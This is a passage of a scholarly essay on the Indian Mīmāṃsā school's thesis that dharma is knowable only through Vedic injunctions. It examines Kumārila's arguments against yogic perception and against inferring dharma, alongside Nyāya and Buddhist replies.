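# Mīmāṃsā's claim that dharma can be known only through the Veda

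## Dharma, Vedic commands and the means of knowledge

Mīmāṃsā (Sanskrit for "inquiry") is a school of Indian philosophy that grew out of the interpretation of the Veda, the oldest scriptures of the Brahmins. Hindu tradition counts it among the six schools that accept the Veda's authority. Its adherents, the Mīmāṃsakas, held that people can learn their dharma, what they ought to do, only from the Veda's commands. They thought that neither the senses nor reasoning could supply this knowledge, and that no teacher, human or divine, could have discovered it unaided. Philosophers of Nyāya, the school of logic and epistemology, agreed that the Veda is reliable, but they came to argue that it is reliable because a trustworthy God composed it. Buddhist epistemologists rejected the Veda and denied that any scripture is an independent means of knowledge.

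Modern readers have often thought poorly of Mīmāṃsā. Ngaihte (2018), in *Dharma and the Enjoined Subject*, repeats the scholar Biderman's complaint that "spiritualists" condemned it as sterile ritualism and philosophers as narrow-minded. Its classical opponents took it more seriously, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kumārila*, virtually every Indian philosopher after Kumārila Bhaṭṭa, the school's most influential thinker, found it necessary to engage with his positions.

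### The Veda and its commands

Historians date the Vedic texts from about 1200 BCE to the early first millennium CE and even later, but Mīmāṃsakas held that nobody composed them. The earlier portion consists of hymns, ritual formulas and prose works on sacrifice called Brāhmaṇas. The later, more speculative Upaniṣads became the chief concern of a sister school, Vedānta. Mīmāṃsā, here short for Pūrva Mīmāṃsā ("prior inquiry"), concentrates on the sacrificial portion, and within it on the commands.

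A sentence of this kind is an injunction (codanā or vidhi). The stock example is "one who desires heaven should offer the agnihotra." The agnihotra is an offering, usually of milk, that a householder makes into the sacred fire every morning and evening. The injunction specifies a person, an action and a result. An observer can see the milk go into the fire but cannot see heaven follow, because it comes after death, and nothing in the look of the milk or flames suggests that it will. If the rite does lead to heaven, people have to learn this in some way other than by observing rites, which is why the disputants returned to this example for centuries.

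The Veda also contains many statements that are not commands, and Mīmāṃsakas did not take most of them literally. Śabara, who wrote the earliest commentary on the school's founding text to survive complete, admitted that statements such as "the trees sat down for a sacrificial session" contradict experience, but he held that their purpose is to praise the rite and so encourage people to perform it. He treated all the Veda's stories this way, and he allowed that the gods who receive the offerings may be only words. Bronkhorst, in *The Origin of Mīmāṃsā as a School of Thought*, connects this with the doctrine that the Veda has no beginning, because a text that has always existed cannot record an event that would have had to come before it. On his reading, Śabara discards everything in the Veda except its injunctions, which no other source of information can contradict.

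Earlier Brahmins had managed without Mīmāṃsā's doctrines about the Veda. Each Vedic school had its own ritual handbooks, which the Sanskritist Elisa Freschi, in History of Philosophy Without Any Gaps' *Elisa Freschi on Mimamsa*, describes as technical works that organized the Vedic material so that people could carry out sacrifices. Mīmāṃsā added reflection on what it was doing, and it claimed that the rites of the different schools were fundamentally the same. Bronkhorst suggests, as a hypothesis, that public debate forced Mīmāṃsā to go further and hold that nobody was ever meant to believe the Vedic myths. Brahmins who needed royal support had to defend themselves against critics, especially Buddhists, and this theory removed the easiest target. There is good evidence that Buddhists ridiculed Brahmin myths from an early date, especially the hymn in which the gods dismember a primordial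 giant and the four classes of society come from his mouth, arms, thighs and feet. Bronkhorst has to infer that this ridicule produced the doctrine, because the Mīmāṃsakas present their doctrines as eternal truths and do not explain how they arose.

### What dharma covers

For Mīmāṃsā, dharma is the beneficial action that a Vedic command makes known. Most such actions are rituals, but they also include moral duties such as giving, while prohibitions identify the opposite of dharma. Early commentary describes dharma as what connects a person with the highest good. The early Mīmāṃsakas were content for this good to be heaven or another result that the Veda attaches to its rites. It did not have to be liberation from rebirth, the highest goal of most other Indian schools.

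Much of the later argument relies on the Mīmāṃsakas' claim that dharma is always "yet to be". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers two readings of the phrase. It may refer to results that arrive only after death, or it may reflect the idea that Vedic commands call on people to keep renewing a ritual world that is never fully realized. On either reading, a command concerns something that does not exist when the listener hears it.

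Mīmāṃsā's rivals used the word dharma differently. In Nyāya, dharma in its technical sense is merit, a quality that right action produces in the self and that later bears fruit as happiness. Buddhists used the word for the Buddha's teaching and for the conduct that accords with it, in which Vedic sacrifice had no place. Jainas, whose central precept is non-injury, held that killing an animal at a sacrifice leads to hell even if the Veda commands it. Much of the time, the schools were still arguing about the same thing, because they all believed that some actions lead to good or bad results beyond this life and that a person badly needs to know which ones.

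Jayanta Bhaṭṭa, a Nyāya philosopher of Kashmir, proposed that a sage might simply see that the agnihotra has the capacity to bring heaven, much as the rest of us know that movement has the capacity to change a thing's location. In *I See What I Should Do*, an English translation of the passage, his Mīmāṃsaka opponent replies that dharma is the content of sentences such as "one ought to give", and that past, present and future do not apply to an "ought". Jayanta thinks this a technicality. He has a point if dharma is a fact about which actions have which results, since a sufficiently gifted observer might detect that fact. But if the "ought" is something beyond the result, seeing the result would not reveal it. Mīmāṃsakas themselves disagreed about this. The followers of Kumārila (Bhāṭṭas) tied dharma closely to the good that an action brings about, while the followers of Prabhākara (Prābhākaras)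 gave priority to the duty itself.

### Means of knowledge

Classical Indian philosophers tried to settle such disputes by asking which means of knowledge (pramāṇa), or reliable source of true cognition, could establish the point. Everyone in the debate accepted perception. Nearly everyone accepted inference, as when a person sees smoke on a hill and concludes that there is fire, relying on an invariable relation (vyāpti) between the two. Testimony (śabda) is knowledge gained from words. Nyāya and Mīmāṃsā also recognised comparison. For example, a traveller who has heard that a certain wild animal resembles a cow can identify the animal on meeting it in the forest.

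Of the schools discussed here, only Mīmāṃsā recognizes two further means of knowledge, postulation and non-apprehension. Postulation (arthāpatti) is assuming what must be true for a known fact to make sense. For example, if Devadatta is fat and never eats by day, he must eat at night. Other schools classed postulation as inference. According to Kumārila, people know by non-apprehension that something is absent, for example that there is no jug in the room.

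| School | Means of knowledge it accepts | What it makes of the Veda on dharma |
|---|---|---|
| Cārvāka (materialists) | perception | an invention by which Brahmins secured a living |
| Buddhist epistemologists | perception, inference | no authority; words inform only by way of inference |
| Jaina | perception, and an indirect kind of knowledge that includes inference and testimony | no authority; the omniscient Jinas taught dharma |
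| Nyāya | perception, inference, comparison, testimony | reliable, as the word of a trustworthy author |
| Mīmāṃsā, Prābhākara | perception, inference, comparison, testimony, postulation | reliable, and without an author |
| Mīmāṃsā, Bhāṭṭa | the same five and non-apprehension | reliable, and without an author |

Part of this disagreement is about classification. The Buddhists accepted that people learn from what they are told, but they explained such learning as inference from the words to what the speaker has in mind, and so saw no need for a third means of knowledge. The classification mattered a great deal to Mīmāṃsā because, if learning from words is a kind of inference, the Veda can teach nothing that inference cannot reach, and the Mīmāṃsakas believed that inference could not reach dharma. They therefore needed language to be a separate means of knowledge with its own objects, as sight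 has colour and hearing has sound.

### Jaimini's claim

The school's founding text, the *Mīmāṃsā Sūtras*, is attributed to Jaimini. Its aphorisms (sūtras) are so compressed that readers need commentaries to follow them. The first aphorism introduces the subject: "now, therefore, the desire to know dharma." The commentator Śabara took "now" to mean after one has learned the Veda. On this reading, Jaimini's intended inquirer is a student who already knows the Vedic commands by heart and wants to understand what they require. The arguments against outsiders start from this student's position.

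Jaimini states the claim in his second aphorism (1.1.2), *codanālakṣaṇo 'rtho dharmaḥ*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy translates it as "dharma is a goal defined by [Vedic] injunction", while *I See What I Should Do* has "Something identified by a rule as 'good' is called a norm". The translations differ partly because *artha* can mean a thing, a purpose or a benefit. *Lakṣaṇa* can also mean either the mark that defines something or the sign by which one comes to know it. Mīmāṃsakas wanted both senses, so they read the aphorism as explaining both what dharma is and how anyone comes to know it. A medieval survey of the Indian schools, which Cowell translated in *The Sarva-Darsana-Samgraha* (1882), also combines the two questions. Its chapter on Jaimini opens with an objector who asks how dharma "is to be defined or proved".

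In the fourth aphorism (1.1.4), Jaimini argues that perception cannot be the basis for knowing dharma because it grasps only what is present. He defines perception as the cognition that arises when a person's senses are in contact with something present. The aphorism mentions no other means of knowledge, but Śabara extended the argument to inference, comparison and postulation, reasoning that they all depend on earlier perception.

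Śabara's best-known statement of the positive side of the claim is in his comment on 1.1.2. He wrote that a command can make known what is past, present or future, what is subtle, hidden or remote, and that nothing else can, including the senses. Since nobody can be commanded to have done something yesterday, Kumārila explained that "command" here stands for language in general. People constantly talk about absent and future things and understand one another. This is hard to deny, but it shows only that words can convey a thought about heaven, which a false sentence does as well as a true one. Jayanta later used nearly the same list of objects to describe what sages perceive.

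### Two theses

Jaimini's aphorism combines two theses. The exclusion thesis is that nothing but the Veda reveals dharma, and the revelation thesis is that the Veda does reveal it. They need separate arguments because someone can accept either one and deny the other. A Cārvāka can grant that neither the senses nor reasoning nor any teacher ever discovered a duty to sacrifice, and conclude that no such duty exists. A Naiyāyika (an adherent of Nyāya) accepts that the Veda reveals dharma but denies that it alone does, because God knew dharma before teaching it and yogis may perceive it too. Most Buddhists deny both theses, holding that the Veda does not reveal dharma and that the Buddha discovered what people need to know.

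Mīmāṃsā therefore cannot establish its claim by elimination alone. Even if every argument against perception, inference and human teachers succeeds, the Veda, as the only remaining candidate, may also fail to provide knowledge of dharma. Proving that the Veda is trustworthy would not be enough either, since other sources could be trustworthy too.

The Mīmāṃsakas relied on two doctrines to support the revelation thesis, intrinsic validity and the authorlessness of the Veda. Intrinsic validity holds that a cognition deserves credit as it stands unless something overrides it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the two doctrines are logically independent, and that critics have often attacked intrinsic validity when they were really objecting to the Veda's authorlessness. Jaimini laid the basis in his fifth aphorism (1.1.5), which asserts that the relation between words and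 their meanings is original and does not depend on convention. *The Introductory Lecture*, an English account from 1909, renders the relation as an "eternal concomitancy" between the command and its purpose, and describes knowledge of it as unfailing.

The thesis that dharma can be known only through the Veda still allows other texts some authority. Brahmins regulated much of their lives by law books and other works of human authorship, which they called smṛti, "tradition". Kumārila accepted these as authorities on dharma so far as they rest on the Veda, so they did not count as a rival source. Where no surviving Vedic passage supported an important custom, he was prepared to infer a lost one. This makes it hard to limit what counts as Vedic, because a defender of almost any established practice can claim that a lost passage supports it.

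### The disputants

Most of these dates are approximate, and for the earlier figures scholars' estimates can differ by a century or more.

- **Jaimini**: named author of the *Mīmāṃsā Sūtras*; near the beginning of the first millennium CE, or earlier.
- **Śabara**: Mīmāṃsā commentator; about 400 CE.
- **Dignāga**: founder of the Buddhist epistemological school; about 480–540, or some decades earlier.
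- **Kumārila**: Mīmāṃsaka, author of the *Ślokavārttika*, a verse commentary on part of Śabara's work; 7th century, perhaps late 6th.
- **Prabhākara**: Mīmāṃsaka, founder of the rival branch; 7th century or about 700.
- **Dharmakīrti**: Buddhist, Dignāga's great successor; between about 550 and 660.
- **Maṇḍana**: Mīmāṃsaka who knew and cited Kumārila's work; about 700.
- **Śāntarakṣita**: Buddhist who quoted Kumārila at length in order to refute him; about 725–788.
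- **Jayanta**: Nyāya philosopher and playwright; late 9th century.
- **Udayana**: Nyāya philosopher, author of the classic Indian defence of God's existence; late 10th or 11th century.

Scholars dispute the chronological order of Kumārila, Dharmakīrti and Bhāviveka, a Buddhist philosopher usually placed in the 6th century. Dharmakīrti clearly responds to Kumārila, but nobody has settled whether Kumārila knew Dharmakīrti's work, or whether Bhāviveka wrote the passages attributed to him that attack Kumārila's views.

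## Perception: the ordinary senses and the sight of yogis

### The argument of aphorism 1.1.4

Jaimini argues in aphorism 1.1.4 that nobody perceives dharma. People perceive only what is present to their senses, he says, and dharma is never present because it is always "yet to be".

All parties accepted the conclusion for ordinary people. They disagreed about yogis, who were widely believed to gain direct awareness of past, future, distant and hidden things through meditation. According to Dixit's *Slokavartika: A Study* (1983), many logicians of Kumārila's time shared this belief and so defined perception to cover what yogis see, but Kumārila refused to make an exception for yogis.

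Kumārila first had to decide what kind of statement the aphorism is. As a definition of perception it is too broad, because someone who mistakes mother-of-pearl for silver also has a cognition that arises from sensory contact. An older commentator tried to repair it by exchanging two words, so that the object a person cognizes must be the same one that the senses touch. Jayanta objected that this still lets in doubt, since a man who wonders whether an upright shape is a post or a person is in sensory contact with one of the two. Kumārila's solution was to read the aphorism as a reminder rather than a definition. On his reading, Jaimini was stating something readers already knew about perception in order to draw a conclusion about dharma. Dixit doubts that Jaimini meant this. The reading does help the argument, because an opponent who could avoid a definition by using the word differently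 still has to answer a claim about how perception works. It also means that Kumārila has to support that claim.

The argument requires only that the object be present when the senses operate, not that the senses literally touch it. Dixit reports that Kumārila suggested Jaimini's word for contact could also mean "operation", which Buddhists could accept, since they thought that the eye and the ear work at a distance.

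### Future, or outside time

Mīmāṃsakas gave two reasons for saying that dharma is not present. The simpler one is that dharma lies in the future, so the ordinary senses cannot perceive it. This alone does not rule out perception by yogis, since they claim to see the future. Against them, the argument depends entirely on the premise that all perception is of the present.

The other reason, which Jayanta's opponent gave, is that an "ought" is not located in time. Watson's *Is there a seeming contradiction in Kumārila's account of I-cognition?* (2026) describes the underlying distinction between what is already established and what is to be done. For Mīmāṃsakas, empirical investigation deals only with established facts, so no discovery about how things are could refute a Vedic command. If this is right, a yogi with perfect foresight could watch a man sacrifice, die and reach heaven without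 seeing that anyone ought to sacrifice.

The second reason looks stronger because it does not require clairvoyance to be impossible, but it needs a further premise, since Kumārila held that some timeless things can be perceived. Freschi (2026) explains in *Kumārila and the limits of perception* that, for him, someone who looks at a brown cow perceives its colour, the cow itself as a substance, and the universal, cowness. Universals are eternal in his system, and people can perceive cowness because the cow in front of them has it. A defender of yogic perception could say that an action has its obligatoriness in the same way, and that most people are too dull to notice it. To answer him, Kumārila must deny that anything in a visible action corresponds to the "ought". He did deny this, but the denial does not follow from the claim that an "ought" has no date.

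One can also locate dharma in the connection between a rite and its result. An essay in *Reverberations of Dharmakirti's Philosophy* presents Kumārila as drawing an absolute line between what the senses can reach and what is essentially beyond them. On this account, the senses can reach the substances, qualities and actions that make up a sacrifice, but not their relation to the expected result. This version fits the Bhāṭṭas' conception of dharma. It also exposes a weakness in Jayanta's comparison of the agnihotra with movement. People who watch something move also see that its location has changed, but nobody, with the disputed exception of yogis, has seen both a sacrifice and the heaven that follows it.

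### Kumārila against the yogis

In the perception chapter of the *Ślokavārttika*, Kumārila argues that a yogi's perception, if it is perception, must have the same nature as any other perception. It must therefore arise from the operation of the senses and so depend on a present object. People do have cognitions of absent things, as when they remember or desire them, but nobody counts these as perceptions. Kumārila treats a yogi's awareness of the future the same way. Ordinary people have hunches that do not depend on the senses, he says, and since these are not enough for certainty, a yogi's are not either.

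Elsewhere in the same work he allows that some people have better senses than others. They may see smaller or more distant things, but practice does not enable anyone to hear colours. If one faculty could perceive every kind of object, he adds, people could see flavours with their eyes. A yogi's senses can therefore differ from other people's only in degree, and sharper senses would not let him perceive a new kind of object.

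The comparison with hearing colours works best against the belief that yogis have unusually powerful visual rays. *Seeing Afar*, a study of these debates that draws on cognitive science, describes this belief, in which the rays travel from the eyes to distant objects and even penetrate spiritual truths. Kumārila has a good answer to it, because a longer ray only reaches further in space and dharma is not located at any distance. Buddhists rejected visual rays and explained yogic perception as an achievement of the mind, so the comparison does not settle the matter against them.

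Both arguments rest on Kumārila's general principle that the means of knowledge people have today, and the kinds of object these reveal, are the only ones there have ever been. *Just like us, just like now* (McCrea 2009), whose title summarizes the principle, examines the tactical implications of the Mīmāṃsā rejection of yogic perception. The tactical gain is considerable, because a Mīmāṃsaka can set aside the visions of Buddhists and Jainas together without investigating any particular visionary, and can leave them to prove that their teacher was an exception. *Dissenting Yogis*, which traces a thousand years of debate between Mīmāṃsakas and Buddhists about meditation, interprets the rejection as an attempt to disarm movements that appealed to meditative experience. Dixit suggests a more specific worry, that if a yogi could see the future, he could see what a sacrifice will bring about,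 and nobody would need to consult the Veda. He thinks the argument deserves attention whatever its motive, which seems right.

If no human being has ever had more than the usual faculties, then no ancient seer of the Brahmins discovered dharma either, so Mīmāṃsakas cannot defend the Veda as a record of what such seers perceived. They must instead defend the separate claim that it has no author. The principle is also a generalization from common experience. Taber, in *Yoga and our Epistemic Predicament*, compares it with David Hume's attitude to miracles. Hume argued that testimony to a violation of the laws of nature is credible only if its falsehood would be a greater miracle than the event. Taber considers this attitude unreasonable when taken to an extreme, because it would have led people to dismiss the first reports of X-rays or of magnetism produced by an electric current.

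### Can anyone speak for everyone's perception?

Jayanta asked whose perception the argument was about. If it is about ordinary people's perception, it is pointless, since nobody claims that they perceive dharma. If it is about the perception of sages, the Mīmāṃsaka is making assertions about something he believes does not exist. He also cannot accept his opponent's account of the sages for the sake of argument. On that account their perception grasps dharma, so he would be arguing that a perception that grasps dharma does not grasp it.

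In *I See What I Should Do* the translator assigns the other side of this exchange to Kumārila, though Jayanta leaves his speakers unnamed. The Mīmāṃsaka replies that he is only drawing out the consequences of his opponents' own view. They call the sage's awareness perception, and perception depends on a present object, so the sage's awareness cannot reach dharma. Jayanta compares this argument to painting without a canvas. The comparison is unfair, because anyone who denies that something exists must be able to say what it would be like. But the Mīmāṃsaka's conclusion holds only if his opponents accept both premises. They can avoid it by denying that a sage's perception is tied to the present, or by no longer calling the sage's awareness perception.

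Jayanta's next objection is more damaging. *I See What I Should Do* renders it as "You don't know that my perception can't grasp normative properties." Anyone who did know this about everyone would himself be a sage. Taken strictly, though, the objection would also stop people from inferring fire from smoke, since nobody has examined all smoke. Jayanta accepted that inference, so he needs to explain why a generalization about human senses deserves less trust than one about smoke. The best explanation available to him is that people disagree about some of the instances, since many of his contemporaries thought they knew of yogis who saw more.

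Jayanta's positive evidence is that perception comes in grades. Cats see in darkness too thick for people, and in the epic *Rāmāyaṇa* the vulture Sampāti sees Rāma's wife in captivity a hundred miles away. The Buddhist Śāntarakṣita had also appealed to the eyesight of animals. Jayanta supposes that there is a highest grade, and that a person who reaches it sees what is subtle, hidden, past or future. When the Mīmāṃsaka repeats that improvement never takes a sense outside its own domain, Jayanta asks how anyone determines the domain. People know that sounds are not visible because they fail to see them while their eyes are working. The Mīmāṃsaka cannot run that test on dharma and a sage's eyes, because he can observe neither. This is a fair reply to the claim that a sage could not possibly see dharma. But Jayanta has not observed a sage do so either, so his argument shows only that no one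 has ruled it out.

### The mind as a sense

Jayanta offers an alternative for opponents who do not accept that a sage's improved eyes could perceive dharma. The sage might apprehend it with the mind, which Jayanta thinks can take anything as its object. "Mind" here translates *manas*, which in Nyāya and Mīmāṃsā is an inner faculty distinct from the self. It connects the self with the outer senses and can also act as a sense itself. Kumārila can reject this argument outright only if he does not accept that the mind can perceive anything on its own.

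Scholars have recently been debating what Kumārila counts as perception. In November 2025 the American Academy of Religion made his critique of yogic perception the starting point of a roundtable, AAR's *Debating Yogic Perception* (2025), with replies from the *Yogasūtras*, two Jaina thinkers and others. A few months later a discussion on the Indian Philosophy Blog turned to mental perception. It began with a puzzle in Freschi's *Does Kumārila accept I-cognition as a kind of perception?* (2026). Kumārila holds that all perception is sense-perception and also that people are directly aware of themselves as an "I", yet no one sees or touches the self. Watson answered that these claims conflict only if "sense-perception" refers to the five outer senses. Kumārila counts the mind as a sixth sense, through which people perceive their pleasure and pain. Freschi replied that she had never excluded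 the mind, but was troubled that the chapter on perception mentions only pleasure and the like as objects of mental perception, and never the "I". Watson's *Is I-cognition for Kumārila a kind of perception?* (2026) lists fifteen reasons to think that, for Kumārila, people perceive the self too. One is that later writers, friendly and hostile, all understood him in this way.

The two scholars therefore disagree about the "I" but agree that Kumārila admits mental perception. This means he can no longer exclude dharma from perception on the ground that the five senses do not reach it, since they do not reach pain either. His remaining ground is that perception requires a present object, and a pain is present when someone feels it. In *The role of manas in perception according to Kumārila* (2026), Freschi adds that for Kumārila the mind does not perceive even a person's own previous cognition.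 She had earlier suggested that this is because the cognition is over. Yogic awareness of the past or future does not count as perception either, because its object is not present.

According to the same article, Kumārila holds that the mind also remembers, combines a series of heard sounds into a word, and registers that something is absent, but he does not class these acts as perception. Dixit remarks that which of the mind's acts to call perceptual then becomes a matter of definition. That would be awkward for Kumārila, because an opponent could agree not to call the sage's knowledge "perception" and still maintain that the sage has it. Kumārila can reply that the difference is real, since a present pain causes awareness of itself, while a future heaven cannot yet cause anything.

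### Jumping, gold and the brother who comes tomorrow

Jayanta's case for the mind rests on the idea that it can improve without limit. The Mīmāṃsaka doubts this, because a man who does nothing but practise jumping will add a few feet to his leap but never clear a mountain or an ocean. Jayanta answers that the jumper is limited by his body, since exercise makes him leaner but doesn't change the phlegm and other matter he is made of. Mental practice, he says, leaves dispositions that accumulate, which is why a student who recites every day gets steadily better at recitation and recall. Meditation also removes partiality and prejudice from the mind, much as repeated firing purifies gold, and Jayanta asks what a sage could fail to see once they are gone. Śāntarakṣita had gone further and used jumping itself to support the claim, arguing that powers grow in proportion to practice.

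Jayanta's comparisons do not show that yogis can perceive dharma. A student who improves at recitation recalls more of what he has learned, but does not begin to recall texts he never heard. Gold can be purified only until it is pure, and it is still gold. A mind free from prejudice would presumably make better use of its evidence, but the dispute is over whether it has any evidence about the agnihotra and heaven. Even if the mind could improve without limit, it might only get better at what it already does.

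Jayanta's example of the mind reaching something new is insight (pratibhā), the sudden conviction about the future that even ordinary people sometimes have. In the traditional form of the example, a girl thinks "my brother will come tomorrow", and the next day he comes. Jayanta argues that such a judgment counts as knowledge if it is connected with its object, the person does not doubt it, nothing overturns it, and no faulty process produced it. He classes it as perception because it does not explicitly involve words, reasons or comparisons, and he identifies the mind as the sense that produces it.

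The Mīmāṃsaka objects that the brother's arrival tomorrow cannot cause his sister's thought of it today. Jayanta replies that the brother exists today and is only absent from the house. He is already someone who is going to come, and he causes the thought, perhaps because his sister knows how often he gets hungry. The Mīmāṃsaka then says that the mind grasps outer things only as the senses have already revealed them, since otherwise no one would be blind. Jayanta answers with judgments such as "sugar is sweet", which people make without tasting the sugar again. He adds that Mīmāṃsakas themselves say that people who see silver see that it is durable, and durability concerns more than the present moment.

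The concession is a real problem for the rule that perception is only of the present. But the sister's hunch that her brother will come tomorrow is a poor model for a sage's knowledge of dharma. She has known him for years and has seen when he tends to visit, so her conviction looks like an unstated inference. No one knows people who sacrificed and went to heaven in a comparable way. She can also find out tomorrow whether she was right, and people take such hunches seriously only because they sometimes prove correct. No one can check an insight about heaven this way in the present life.

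### Vividness and the lover's delusion

Dharmakīrti explained the meditator's sight differently. He held that if a person contemplates something intensely for long enough, it becomes vivid and eventually appears as though it were in front of him. *The Buddhist's Guide to Self-Destruction* explains a later version of this theory, Jñānaśrīmitra's, in which cultivation makes a thought so vivid that it loses its conceptual character and affects the meditator as if it came from outside. Buddhist epistemologists held that perception is free of concepts, so this loss of conceptual character was how someone could come to perceive a doctrine he had first learned and reasoned about.

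In support, Dharmakīrti observed that people overcome by grief, longing or nightmares see unreal things as if they were in front of them. Jayanta quotes the verse with approval, but his opponent objects that these are all errors. The opponent argues that a lover who sees his absent beloved is deluded, which shows that contemplation can produce vividness without any contribution from the object.

Jayanta replies that he meant to compare only the vividness. The lover's vision is false because other cognitions overturn it, whereas nothing overturns a sage's vision of dharma. This reply uses Mīmāṃsā's own doctrine of intrinsic validity against it, since on that doctrine people should credit a cognition until something overrides it. Mīmāṃsakas cannot easily object that the absence of a contrary cognition means little when no one can look for a heaven after death, as the lover's friends can look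 and find nobody there. Freschi and Watson agree that on Kumārila's view nothing could falsify what the Veda teaches about duty either. Kumārila has to argue instead that meditation is a source with known faults and that the Veda has no author whose faults could affect it.

Dharmakīrti recognized this difficulty. Buddhists trained by visualizing a corpse in successive stages of decay, and he acknowledged that the corpse, however vivid, was imaginary. He therefore required yogic perception to be reliable, which meant, as Taber explains, that other means of knowledge, especially reasoning, must first establish its object. Dharmakīrti believed that the Four Noble Truths, the Buddha's central teaching about suffering and its end, met this condition because he could prove them. The condition answers the objection about the lover, but it also means that meditation cannot reveal a duty that reasoning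 cannot reach. If Mīmāṃsā is right that dharma cannot be inferred, a yogi whose perception meets this condition will not perceive dharma either.

Ratnakīrti, an 11th-century Buddhist, tried to prove that the Buddha's kind of vision is at least possible. He argued that any mental content a person cultivates attentively, continuously and for a long time can become vivid, as a lovesick man's image of a girl does. The Buddha cultivated the Four Noble Truths in this way, and because they concern everything, a vivid intuition of them would take in all things past, present and future. Vācaspati Miśra, a Brahmin philosopher, had already attacked an earlier version of the argument. He imagined someone who sees smoke on a ridge, infers a fire and meditates on it until he pictures it vividly. When that person climbs the ridge, the actual fire will usually look quite different, because his image came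 from meditation rather than from the fire. Ratnakīrti answered that nobody meditates on a fire, and that the contemplation he had in mind destroys ignorance and desire, and with them the restrictions that normally limit perception to what is near in space and time.

Taber thinks this answer ruins the proof. The rules of Indian debate require an inference to have an example that both sides accept. The lovesick man no longer qualifies because his contemplation is the wrong kind, and the only examples of the right kind are yogis, whose vision is in dispute. Many meditators also practise for years and see nothing. Taber concludes that no argument from ordinary experience can show yogic perception to be possible, because ordinary experience consistently counts against it. He also concludes that nobody can prove it impossible, since the laws of nature as now understood may be incomplete.

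Taber says a mere possibility of this kind is not enough reason to take yogis' reports at face value. But it still challenges Mīmāṃsā's claim that perception cannot reveal dharma to anyone. On the future reading, Kumārila has shown only that his opponents lack a credible case of someone who perceived dharma. To show that no one could perceive it, he must rely on the other reading and maintain that an "ought" is not the kind of thing a person could see, however far into the future they saw.

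## Inference: why no sign of dharma can be found

Kumārila argued that inference cannot give people their first knowledge of dharma, because it only extends what they have already learned by perception. He was answering the objection that people infer many things they cannot perceive, so someone might be able to infer that the agnihotra leads to heaven even if nobody sees that it does.

### Smoke on a hill

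When a man infers from smoke that there is fire on a hill, the smoke is the sign (liṅga) of the fire. He has learned the invariable relation between the two from kitchens, where he saw smoke and fire together, and from places such as lakes, where he saw neither. Śrīdhara, a 10th-century philosopher of Vaiśeṣika, Nyāya's sister school, describes the steps in a commentary that Ganganatha Jha translated in *Padarthadharmasamgraha and Nyayakandali* (1915). The man already knows that there is fire wherever there is smoke, and no smoke where there is no fire. He sees smoke, is certain that it is not vapour, remembers the relation, and infers the fire.

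Kumārila also asked what the man infers, since he can already see the hill and already knew that fire exists. As Dixit explains, Kumārila's answer was that the man infers the hill as having fire. An inference about dharma must likewise show that a particular action, such as the agnihotra, has the property of leading to heaven or of being a duty.

*The Buddhist Philosophy of Universal Flux* describes a difficulty with every inference. A person cannot observe all past, present and future cases, and if he could, he would have nothing left to infer. Nor can he infer the relation between smoke and fire, because that inference would depend on another invariable relation.

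Kumārila answered this general problem by saying that some things depend on others in reality. *Another Look at avinābhāva and niyama in Kumārila's Exegetical Works* (Yoshimizu 2020) collects Kumārila's examples of this "natural restriction" (niyama). An effect depends on its cause, so people can infer the cause from the effect. A śiṃśapā is a kind of tree, so anyone who recognizes a śiṃśapā knows it is a tree. When the constellation Kṛttikā appears in the night sky, Rohiṇī will soon appear too.

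The last example matters for dharma because it concerns the future. Jaimini could argue that dharma can't be perceived because it is "yet to be", but people can infer some future events, such as which stars will rise next, if they have watched the sky on other nights. To rule out inference too, Kumārila has to show that nobody has watched sacrifices and their results in a comparable way.

### An inference about the agnihotra

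Suppose a boy watches his father make the morning agnihotra offering and wants to infer, without relying on the Veda, that the rite leads to heaven. The agnihotra takes the place of the hill, and leading to heaven takes the place of the fire. He needs a sign that he can observe in the rite, as the man observes smoke on the hill. He sees his father give up something valuable by putting it into the ritual fire, and he chooses this as his sign.

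The inference fails at the next step, where he has to remember that actions of this sort lead to heaven, because he never learned that relation. He has seen smoke and fire together in the kitchen. He has also seen many offerings, but he has never seen heaven follow one, and neither has anyone he could ask. Nor does he know of any cases where people made no offerings and failed to reach heaven.

Choosing a different sign does not help. He can observe that the rite takes effort or that respected people perform it, but he has not observed that actions with either feature lead to heaven. He might try a feature that only the agnihotra has. No other action could then serve as a counterexample, but none could serve as a supporting example either. Yoshimizu reports that Kumārila objected to signs of this kind in his *Bṛhaṭṭīkā*, a work that survives only in quotations. The textbook example is the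 argument that sound is eternal because it is audible. Nothing except sound is audible, so there is no other case on which to test the connection.

Ordinary work offers a more promising sign, since its benefits often come later. Ujjwala Jha notes in *Mīmāṁsā Theory of Apūrva* that Kumārila cites farming, study and drinking ghee as actions with delayed results. The boy could argue that the agnihotra, being serious work, will also bring a later benefit. But plenty of serious work produces no benefit. The farmer expects rice because he has seen it grow from the same kind of seed, whereas the boy has no such reason to expect heaven, or any other particular benefit, from offering milk into a fire.

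Dharmakīrti allowed people to infer that an effect will arise when its complete cause is present, meaning the main cause together with all the other conditions it needs. According to Yoshimizu, Kumārila could not treat a sacrifice as the complete cause of heaven because nobody can discover empirically how it produces its result. Yoshimizu traces this to Mīmāṃsā's presupposition that the Veda alone has authority over dharma. The argument would be circular if that were the only reason, but another is that nobody has observed a sacrificer arriving in heaven, which a person can accept whatever he thinks of the Veda.

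The Veda also prescribes rites for results in this life, such as children, and an observer could check whether couples who perform the rite have children more often than others. If they did, he could infer that the rite works. But he could conclude nothing about the agnihotra, which is said to lead to heaven, without some connection between the two results. He might reason that the same scripture recommends both rites and has proved right about one of them, but then he would be relying on trust in the scripture rather than inferring the result from the rite itself.

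Śabara used the lack of observations to defend the command to sacrifice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a person who understands the command may reject it only if he knows that someone performed the rite and did not go to heaven. No one can know this. A critic therefore cannot infer from experience that the agnihotra fails, but this does not help the boy, who was looking for evidence that it succeeds.

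### Kumārila's regress

Kumārila states the general argument in the *Ślokavārttika*'s chapter on aphorism 1.1.4. A person can infer something only after grasping the sign and its relation to what it signifies. As Dixit summarizes the passage, the person must have frequently observed the two together, which is impossible with dharma because dharma cannot be observed.

Kumārila argues that the relation cannot be learned by another inference, because that inference would also need a sign, something for it to signify and a relation between them, so the same problem would arise again. Suppose the boy says that offerings lead to heaven because they please the gods. He now has to know both that offerings please the gods and that pleasing the gods leads to heaven, and he has observed neither. He can add that the gods reward whoever feeds them, but he has not observed that either, and no further step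 he adds will be one he can check by observation.

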